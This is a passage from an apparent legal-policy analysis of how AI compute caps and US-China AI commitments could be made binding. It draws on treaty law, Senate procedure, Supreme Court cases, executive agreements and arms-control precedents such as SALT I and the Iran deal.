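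The texts also leave out what each side would have to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which began with a memorandum that American and Soviet representatives signed in Geneva in June 1963. Its annex specified teleprinters at both ends, a cable route from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. A government that failed to keep its end working would clearly have broken the memorandum.

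Just before the Shenzhen summit, the AI channel between the United States and China was not yet operating, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026). Bessent said they would use the summit talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems. They could make the channel binding by signing a short agreement that defines an incident and sets a deadline for reporting it.

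### Declarations at AI summits

The declarations from international AI summits have many more signatories, but weaker wording. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023. They resolved to work together on AI safety and *encouraged* developers to be open about how they plan to deal with risks. Encouraging developers does not oblige them to act, and the declaration has no clauses on entry into force, withdrawal or disputes.

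At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a smaller group of leaders issued a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement. The ministers' statement is more relevant to a compute cap because it covers thresholds above which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards. But the ministers said only that they aimed to develop proposals before the next summit. China attended but did not join the ministers' statement.

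More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. MeriTalk describes it as non-binding and quotes its emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures". A government could support that language without imposing any limits on AI companies. The number of signatories does not give the declaration more legal force, though more countries may have signed because it commits them to so little.

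In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The signatories say they will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reports. The declaration is more practical than the New Delhi text, but a promise to "work together" does not specify what Singapore, for example, must do about a particular shipment of chips. Like the New Delhi text, it is probably a political commitment. Each country would carry it out through its own export laws, which can bind companies whether or not the declaration itself is binding.

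### After a breach

A state that breaks a binding promise must stop the violation and repair the harm it has caused, by restoring the earlier situation if possible and otherwise by paying compensation. If the United States and China had agreed by treaty to keep training runs below 10^26 operations and one of them secretly trained a model above that limit, the other could demand that it stop using the model and delete the weights, though it would be difficult to prove that every copy was gone.

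The injured state can also take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer to make the wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve military force or violate basic human rights. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London for the last leg of its flights to Paris. The United States believed this broke an air-transport agreement and ordered a halt to certain Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal found that Pan Am had been entitled to change aircraft and that the American response was not disproportionate.

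If one side seriously breaches a treaty between two countries, the other may suspend or end it. The United States suspended a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, and left it six months later. This remedy protects a country from being the only one to obey, but using it on a treaty limiting AI would lift the limit for both sides.

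Breaking a political commitment does not justify countermeasures, because it is not a legal wrong. The other government may still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as cancelling talks or refusing to sell goods that no treaty obliges it to sell. These responses can do as much harm as countermeasures, and they need no breach to justify them. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

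Few disputes between major powers reach an international court, because both sides must consent. States can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) through a general declaration, a treaty clause or an agreement to submit a particular dispute. China has no general declaration in force. The United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. An AI treaty between China and the United States would therefore need a clause giving the ICJ or an arbitration tribunal the power to decide disputes.

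Even a judgment may not make a state comply. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. China also has a veto on the Council.

### When a non-binding promise can work

Governments often keep promises that no court could enforce, because they want the other side to keep its promises too. A political commitment can also take effect quickly and change with the technology. That is a serious advantage over a treaty that takes years to negotiate and ratify, because an AI threshold may be out of date within a year or two.

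The United States and the Soviet Union made some large nuclear reductions without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and destroy them. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from deployment. But the announcements did not provide for inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

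A 2015 promise about hacking is closer to AI. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computers for commercial gain. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China. The fall had begun more than a year before the announcement, so the promise can explain at most part of it. By 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency had publicly accused China of breaking the deal. Outsiders found it hard to tell whether a theft had state backing and whether the hackers had just become better at hiding.

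A binding treaty would not have solved that problem. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which is legally binding but has no inspection system, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When a promise is easy to break in secret, the means of checking compliance probably matter more than whether it is legally binding.

The Shenzhen understanding would be especially hard to check. A missile strike looks much the same from outside whether an officer chose the target or accepted a computer's choice, and neither army would want to show a rival its command software. Compliance with the compute cap would be easier to check, because the largest training runs need big data centres that use a lot of electricity. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training one huge model or running thousands of smaller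 jobs. Without access to the chips or reliable records of their use, Washington and Beijing would each have to trust the other's count of computing operations.

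## Treaties approved by the Senate

Trump and Xi could turn the Shenzhen understanding into a treaty. In US constitutional usage, an international agreement is a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present have approved it. Even a treaty does not always give American courts a rule they can apply.

### From negotiation to entry into force

The president's diplomats negotiate the text, and the president or an authorised official signs it. Signing does not yet commit the United States to carry out the treaty. But under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a country that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. If the United States signed a treaty containing the compute cap and then rushed through a federal run of 10^28 operations before the treaty took effect, it would arguably breach this duty. A country can end the duty by announcing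 that it will not join, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

The president then sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee examines it first. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so a labour convention that Harry Truman submitted in 1949 is still pending.

Senators can amend the text by majority vote, according to the procedure manual published by the Government Publishing Office, but the other countries would have to accept the change. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the final vote is on a "resolution of ratification", which gives the Senate's advice and consent, rather than on the treaty itself. In December 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 for a convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes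 short of the two-thirds it needed.

The Senate votes on a "resolution of ratification", but it does not ratify treaties. Arthur Rynearson, a former Senate lawyer, says in an interview published by the U.S. Senate that only the president can do that, and that he may decline even after the Senate has consented. The mistake is common and appears even in the official summary of a U.S. Supreme Court opinion (2008), which refers to "the Senate that ratified it". If the Senate approved a treaty on AI training and Trump then declined to ratify it, the United States would not be bound, and the Senate could not override his decision the way Congress can override a veto.

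The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent. A reservation changes what the United States is agreeing to do, while an understanding records how the United States interprets a clause. The president must respect these conditions if he ratifies the treaty, which he does by signing a formal document and depositing it with whoever keeps the treaty's records.

A treaty's text sets when it enters into force, often after a certain number of countries have ratified it. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not consent until 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26 and with 28 conditions. Bill Clinton ratified it the next day, four days before it entered into force.

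A treaty containing the compute cap would need as many Senate votes as overriding a veto, which means at least 11 Republicans if every senator were present. It would therefore be harder to limit American developers by treaty than by a statute that Trump was willing to sign. The main advantage of a treaty is that it can also bind China.

### *Foster v. Neilson* and *Medellín v. Texas*

Courts can apply a self-executing treaty as domestic law without a further statute. The distinction between self-executing and other treaties goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land in territory that both Spain and the United States had claimed. Two men relied on an 1804 grant from a Spanish governor. In an 1819 treaty, Spain and the United States had agreed that Spain's earlier grants "shall be ratified and confirmed".

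Chief Justice John Marshall read these words as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants later. He accepted that courts normally apply a treaty as law, because the Supremacy Clause includes treaties in "the supreme Law of the Land". But when a country promises in a treaty to do something, he reasoned, its legislature must carry out the promise before courts have a rule to apply. Congress had not confirmed the grant, so the two men lost.

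Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), the Court looked at the Spanish text of the same article, which suggested that the treaty itself confirmed the grants. Marshall now read the article as self-executing. Small differences in wording can therefore decide whether a treaty gives anyone rights in court.

The leading modern case concerns José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom a Texas court sentenced to death for taking part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police had not told him that he could ask them to notify the Mexican consulate, a right guaranteed by the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that Medellín and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reconsidered. President George W. Bush wrote a memorandum stating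 that state courts would carry out the judgment. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised the violation too late under state rules.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. Nobody disputed that international law required the United States to comply with the ICJ's judgment. Under the UN Charter, however, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions in its cases, and Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act in the future, not as an instruction to judges. If a country does not comply, the Charter's remedy is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that this arrangement let the president and Congress choose whether to comply, and that they would lose that choice if American courts had to enforce every ICJ judgment automatically.

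Congress must act to turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law, so under *Youngstown* Bush could not do it alone by issuing a memorandum. Texas acted lawfully under American law when it executed Medellín in August 2008, but the ICJ held the following year that the United States had broken its obligations by letting the execution go ahead.

Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that judges should decide whether to apply a treaty clause directly by considering practical matters, such as whether it concerns individual rights that courts are used to enforcing. He thought the majority was wrong to look for the answer in the treaty's text. Countries give treaties domestic effect in different ways, so negotiators rarely write down whether courts should apply a clause directly.

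In a debate published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, one participant argued that treaties without direct effect are generally inconsistent with the Supremacy Clause, which covers "all Treaties". Another replied that if a treaty contains only a promise to pass legislation, the clause makes only that promise supreme. No justice in *Medellín* accepted the broad objection to such treaties. The Senate now often avoids the argument by declaring, when it consents to a treaty, whether the treaty is self-executing.

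### Spending, crimes and constitutional rights

A treaty cannot appropriate money. The United States bought Alaska by treaty in 1867, and its troops took possession that October. The House, which has no vote on treaties, did not approve the $7.2 million for Russia until July 1868.

On the usual view, a treaty cannot create a federal crime. Two countries can agree to imprison people who train dangerous models, but a prosecutor would need an act of Congress that defines the offence and the penalty.

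A treaty also cannot take away constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the military convictions of two women who had killed their soldier husbands on American bases abroad. Agreements with Britain and Japan allowed the trials, but four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. A developer could therefore raise the free-speech argument against the compute cap even if a treaty imposed it.

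### Carrying out the compute cap

Suppose the United States and China ratified a treaty under which each country "shall ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction, its own government included, trains a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence". An American judge would probably read "shall ensure" as a promise to legislate.

| Clause in the treaty | Effect of ratification alone | What Congress would have to add |
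|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies obey the cap | The president can order them to comply | A statute, if the limit is to survive a change of orders |
| Companies obey the cap | Probably no rule that a court could apply | A prohibition, a licensing office and criteria for licences |
| Violators face punishment | None | Crimes and fines |
| Foreign inspectors visit data centres | The president can admit them to federal sites | Rules on warrants, private property and trade secrets |
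| Each country helps to pay for inspections | None | An appropriation |

A drafter could write the second clause to apply directly to companies. American courts have long applied some treaties this way, including one on airlines' liability to injured passengers. A judge might then be able to forbid a run of 10^27 operations, but the clause would still refer to a federal licence that no office existed to grant.

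The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how Congress could fill these gaps. It requires every member country to pass criminal laws forbidding its own people to do what the convention forbids governments to do. Congress passed these laws in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998, almost 18 months after the convention took effect. Until then, the United States was obliged under the convention to open private chemical plants to inspection but had no adequate law to compel their owners to cooperate. Inspections of American companies did not begin until 2000.

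The 1998 act made it a crime to develop, possess or use a chemical weapon. It required companies to keep records and report on certain chemicals, and it let the government get a warrant when an owner refused to admit inspectors. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection he thought might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. A statute on AI training could contain the same exception, which would let the president keep Chinese inspectors out of a classified Pentagon data centre. China would probably claim the same right to refuse.

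### The reach of an implementing statute

The treaty power can give Congress authority it might otherwise lack. In 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds, but two federal courts held that the birds were a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that crossed the border, and Congress passed a new act in 1918 to carry it out. Missouri sued the federal game warden who enforced the act there, and in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld the act by seven votes to two. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws needed to carry it out.

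Supporters of the compute cap may not need this argument, because Congress can probably regulate frontier training under its power over interstate commerce. But if the courts rejected that view, a treaty with China would give the cap another constitutional basis.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) made courts more cautious about statutes that implement treaties. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on her best friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob after discovering that her husband was the father of the friend's child. The friend suffered only a minor burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received six years in prison.

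All nine justices agreed that her conviction should be overturned. Roberts, writing for six of them, found it unlikely that Congress had meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons offence. States traditionally prosecute such crimes, so Congress would have had to make that intention clear. The other three wanted to go further. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the act plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional to that extent, because a treaty should not expand the powers of Congress. The majority did not rule on whether a treaty can do this, so *Missouri v. Holland* is still good law.

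A training run of 10^26 operations is much more clearly an international concern than the poisoned doorknob in *Bond*. The case would matter more for a statute that also covered small clusters of chips, such as those in a university laboratory. Congress should specify the size of cluster it means to regulate rather than leave prosecutors to rely on a general ban on "dangerous AI activities".

### Later statutes

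When a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, American courts apply whichever came later. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), merchants wanted to import Dominican sugar duty-free. The United States had promised in an 1867 treaty not to charge higher duties on Dominican goods than on those of other countries, and Hawaii, then independent, could send sugar duty-free under its own treaty. The Court doubted that the promise covered a special bargain like Hawaii's. It added that even if the promise did, Congress had since imposed a duty on the sugar, and judges had to apply the later act. If the Dominican Republic thought the United States had broken its promise, it could complain to the president or Congress.

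Courts do not readily find such a conflict. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the coast guard had boarded a British ship carrying alcohol during Prohibition. A 1922 statute allowed boarding within 12 miles of the coast, but a 1924 treaty with Britain allowed the United States to board British ships only within an hour's sailing of the coast. Congress re-enacted the 12-mile rule in 1930 without mentioning the treaty. The Court held that the treaty still limited the coast guard, because Congress had not clearly expressed an intention to override it.

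The compute cap would be easier to undo because American developers would be bound by the implementing statute, which Congress could repeal. The United States would still have its treaty obligation to China.

### Withdrawal

The Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. Most modern treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, and presidents claim they can give this notice without Congress.

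In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. The treaty allowed either side to leave with a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices considered it a political dispute that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case premature because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter. Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled that Carter had the power to end the treaty, based on the president's authority to recognise foreign governments.

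Since then presidents have withdrawn from several arms-control treaties without a vote. In 2020 the Trump administration went further and disregarded a requirement Congress had set for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of withdrawal, but the administration gave notice without waiting. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not impose the delay, because the Constitution gives the president control over carrying out treaties and conducting diplomacy.

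Congress set a stricter limit for NATO in December 2023. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, or to use federal money to do so, without either the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. A president who ignored this law would be in Jackson's third category in *Youngstown*. Carter was not in that category when he ended the Taiwan treaty, because no statute had forbidden it. A president who defied the NATO law would argue that Congress cannot restrict the power to withdraw from treaties, and the courts have not settled that question.

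In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements. Most were bodies that the United States could leave by ending its participation and funding, but the list also included the 1992 UN climate convention, a treaty that the Senate had approved. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice. Lawyers will disagree about whether a later president needs a new Senate vote to rejoin. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith has argued that a president can still use the Senate's original consent.

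Congress could write a restriction like the NATO one into the statute that implements a compute treaty. The statute would also give the cap some protection, because if a president withdrew from the treaty, American developers would still need licences until Congress repealed the law. They would, however, have a new argument against it in court if *Missouri v. Holland* had been its only constitutional basis.

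### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is a convention negotiated at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Countries that join the convention must adopt or maintain measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on behalf of those authorities. For other companies, a country only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

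Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention must declare how it will deal with companies that aren't acting on behalf of a public authority. Norway promised to apply the convention's main principles and obligations to them in full, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The EU said it would rely on its AI Act.

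The convention would do almost nothing to limit frontier training. It sets no compute threshold and largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use. It also excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects such exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to limit its effectiveness. Even if the United States joined, OpenAI could train a model with 10^27 operations without violating the convention.

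The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed, and only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. China had not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a three-month wait before it enters into force, according to LexBlog. The EU counts toward the five but is not a member state. If four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

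The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification often requires parliamentary approval and new domestic rules, which take time. Governments may also be wary of the regular conference of members that would begin once the convention took effect. The conference could not punish anyone, but it would review how members carried out the convention and could gradually develop shared expectations. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty that has so far required little of them.

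### Draft treaties on superintelligence

Campaigners and researchers have drafted much stricter treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), accepts that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

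The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the compute cap. It also bans using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval in advance, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. They also want to restrict research on such algorithms.

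Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in declared and monitored facilities. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them manage

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

At full speed, the largest unmonitored cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but it would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone could still try to combine many small clusters, so the draft also forbids networking them to get around the limit.

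Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register the chips. The United States and China would run the system through an executive council in which each would have a veto. Before a run above 10^22 operations could start, inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve it in writing. If the council suspected a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

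These clauses would need a much larger implementing statute than the compute cap would. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 chemical weapons act as a precedent, and suggest that the government could take over private chips by paying compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires. Congress would have to appropriate a very large sum for this. If a Chinese inspector blocked an American company's training run, the company would probably argue that Congress cannot give a foreign government regulatory power inside the United States.

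Changes to the thresholds raise a similar problem. A technical body could adjust the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council agreed to keep them. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) concerned a limit on the use of a pesticide set by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The D.C. Circuit held that decisions made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because it doubted that an international body could constitutionally make such law. Congress could reduce this problem by authorising an American agency to adopt each new threshold as a regulation.

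A country could leave MIRI's draft agreement with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. This wording follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days. Before leaving, a country would also have to give up its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, a condition that Scher and colleagues could not readily find in earlier treaties. A president who wanted to withdraw to resume the AI race would therefore have to meet this condition first or break the agreement.

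Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that had left or never joined. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments deny that it permits a strike against a danger that might emerge later. A country that never joined would not have consented to the clause. Under article 103, UN members' duties under the Charter also prevail over their other treaties, so the agreement could not by itself make such a strike lawful.

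## International agreements made without a two-thirds Senate vote

A president who lacks the 67 Senate votes for an AI treaty may still be able to make a binding agreement with China. Since the Second World War, presidents have made more than nine-tenths of the country's international agreements as executive agreements, which do not require a two-thirds Senate vote. Under international law these are treaties like any other, so China could hold the United States to one. Their force in American law depends on where the president got the authority to make them.

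### Three sources of authority

vLex's *Executive Agreements* distinguishes three kinds of executive agreement by the source of that authority. A *congressional-executive agreement* rests on a statute or joint resolution. Congress can authorise the agreement in advance, as it did in 1792 when it let the postmaster general arrange to exchange mail with foreign post offices. It can also approve a finished text, as it did in 1993 with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The Senate passed the NAFTA bill by 61 votes to 38, which would not have been enough for a treaty.

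A *treaty-based agreement* gets its authority from a treaty that the Senate has already approved. In *Wilson v. Girard* (1957), the Supreme Court allowed the United States to let a Japanese court try William Girard, an American soldier who had killed a Japanese woman. The United States had agreed to the trial under an executive agreement about crimes by its troops in Japan. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that the security treaty with Japan had provided for such an agreement, and that senators knew about the planned agreement when they approved the treaty. No treaty that the United States has ratified covers AI training. If the Senate approved one, the treaty could let the president agree to later changes to the compute threshold without another Senate vote.

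A *sole executive agreement* rests only on the president's constitutional powers. The State Department cited just those powers for the April 2025 agreement that set up an investment fund with Ukraine. More often it cites a statute, and sometimes it cites the president's powers as well without explaining whether it needs both.

A political commitment needs none of these sources. The State Department's rules, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) in the Code of Federal Regulations, distinguish it from an executive agreement by whether the parties intend to be legally bound, which is also the test in international law. Their example is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", which is too vague to be binding.

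### What a president can agree alone

In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government. As part of the settlement, the Soviets transferred to the United States their claims to the American assets of Russian companies they had nationalised. One of these companies had deposited money with August Belmont, a New York banker. New York's policy was not to enforce foreign confiscations, but in *United States v. Belmont* (1937) the Supreme Court held that this policy could not override the agreement, and that Roosevelt had not needed the Senate's consent to make it. According to EBSCO, the Court took the same view of the settlement in *United States v. Pink* (1942), a dispute over the assets of a Russian insurance company.

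Unlike the two earlier cases, *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) did not involve the recognition of a foreign government, which is the president's decision. Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was suing Iran's atomic energy organisation for about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant. In January 1981 Iran released the embassy hostages under an agreement that required the United States to end such lawsuits and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Ronald Reagan, who had just taken office, suspended the lawsuits by executive order.

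The Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act let the president send the frozen assets back to Iran. No statute let him suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension because presidents had settled claims against foreign governments for well over a century. Congress had not objected to the practice and had passed laws to help distribute the proceeds. Justice William Rehnquist stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not give presidents an unlimited power to settle claims.

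In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. In 2000 Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would compensate victims of the Nazis, including people whose insurers had never paid them. He promised to use his best efforts to persuade American states to leave insurance claims to the foundation and related bodies. The agreement did not forbid laws like California's, but the Court held that the law conflicted with the president's policy of encouraging voluntary settlements. Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* quotes the Court's general statement that valid executive agreements "are fit to preempt state law, just as treaties are". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that none of the executive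 agreements at issue mentioned disclosure.

George W. Bush's lawyers relied on these cases in *Medellín*, arguing that a president who can settle a dispute with Iran can also settle one with Mexico by telling Texas courts to obey the ICJ. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the earlier cases involved only the settlement of civil claims between Americans and foreigners, a long presidential practice that Congress had accepted. No similar practice supported giving orders to state criminal courts. Nelson's *From Muddled to Medellin* welcomes this as a limit on a doctrine that the Court had confused with overly broad statements. But *Medellín* did not overrule the earlier cases, so government lawyers can still cite *Garamendi*.

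If Trump and Xi signed the compute cap as a sole executive agreement, the United States would owe China a legal duty to honor it, and Trump could order federal agencies to respect it. OpenAI would still have no duty to obey it. Presidents have no accepted practice of regulating American industry through agreements with foreign governments, so *Youngstown* would remain an obstacle to imposing the cap on companies.

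The agreement might have more effect on the states. If it promised China a single American system for reporting large training runs, federal lawyers could argue that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act interfered with the agreement. They would probably lose, because states have long regulated the safety of businesses and the agreement would not settle any claims. But their argument would be stronger than one based only on Order 14365, which does not implement an agreement with another country.

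### The arms-control statute

Since 1961 a statute has restricted the president's power to limit American arms without Congress. The current version, 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), bars actions under any act of Congress from obliging the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. Congress added the condition about military significance in 1994. The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which advises the executive branch on law, reads the section as permitting either a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement.

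The section applies only to actions that "would obligate" the United States, so a president can make a political commitment about weapons without violating it. A president might also claim to be acting under the Constitution rather than an "Act". That reading would leave the section with little effect, since presidents can always claim constitutional authority to negotiate.

Whether the section covers AI depends mainly on the word "armaments". A targeting system inside a drone is part of a weapon, so an agreement that banned drones from choosing their own targets would almost certainly limit armaments. A rule that a human must approve each strike is a less clear case, because an army could keep all its weapons and change only how it used them. But if the rule made a large drone fleet too slow to fight effectively, it would limit the armed forces themselves, which the section also covers.

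Training compute is harder to classify. A data centre cannot be used directly as a weapon, and the same chips can train a medical model or a military one. Section 2576 of the same chapter deals with "armaments" and "technology with potential military application" in separate paragraphs, which suggests that Congress saw a difference. This is weak evidence, because the second paragraph also mentions "weapons systems", which are surely armaments. The act's definition of arms control, which covers "armaments of all kinds", may support a broader reading. If advanced models come to determine the outcome of battles, a limit on training them would work much like a limit on building weapons.

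How the government regulates model weights suggests that most are not armaments. The 2025 diffusion rule put the weights of large closed models under the Commerce Department's controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department keeps a separate list for weapons and closely related software. A model that the Pentagon had adapted to select targets could belong on that list, but a general chatbot would not.

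The compute cap might fall outside the statute for a different reason. It allows large runs with a federal licence, so the agreement would hardly limit American forces if each government could license its own military, but the limit would be militarily significant if the Pentagon also needed China's approval. No court has decided how § 2573 applies to AI. A president would be safest asking Congress for approval, which would be needed anyway to make private developers comply with the cap.

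### The 1972 missile freeze

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One limited defences against missiles indefinitely, and Nixon sent it to the Senate as a treaty. The other, usually called the SALT I interim agreement, was the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles. It froze the number of missile launchers on land and in submarines for up to five years while the two countries negotiated a more lasting agreement. Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve it by joint resolution.

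The House passed the joint resolution approving the 1972 SALT I interim agreement by 329 votes to 7, and the Senate passed it by 88 to 2. The Senate vote was well above two-thirds, so the agreement could easily have become a treaty. The joint resolution gave the House a vote and satisfied the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. Nixon signed it on 30 September, and the freeze on missile launchers took effect three days later, according to the Office of Legal Counsel.

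Congress also used the resolution to influence the next negotiation. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, persuaded Congress to add a clause urging the president to seek a treaty that did not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The clause did not bind Nixon or his successors, but the treaty outline that Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on in 1974 set equal totals for both sides.

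The freeze expired in October 1977, before the new treaty was ready. Each government declared that it would keep observing the same missile limits for the time being, so a political commitment replaced the binding agreement. Carter's officials described the American declaration as a statement of policy and not an obligation, which kept it outside the 1961 statute.

SALT I is only a partial model for the compute cap. The missiles belonged to the two governments, so Congress did not have to regulate any companies. Each side could also count the other's launchers by satellite.

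### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and admit inspectors. In return, the other countries would lift sanctions. The deal ran to more than 150 pages, including annexes, but nobody signed it. In November 2015 the State Department told Congress that the deal rested on political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

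Barack Obama could carry out the American side of the Iran nuclear deal because the sanctions statutes let him waive many of the penalties. Congress had given itself time to review the deal, and 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 needed to end a Democratic filibuster.

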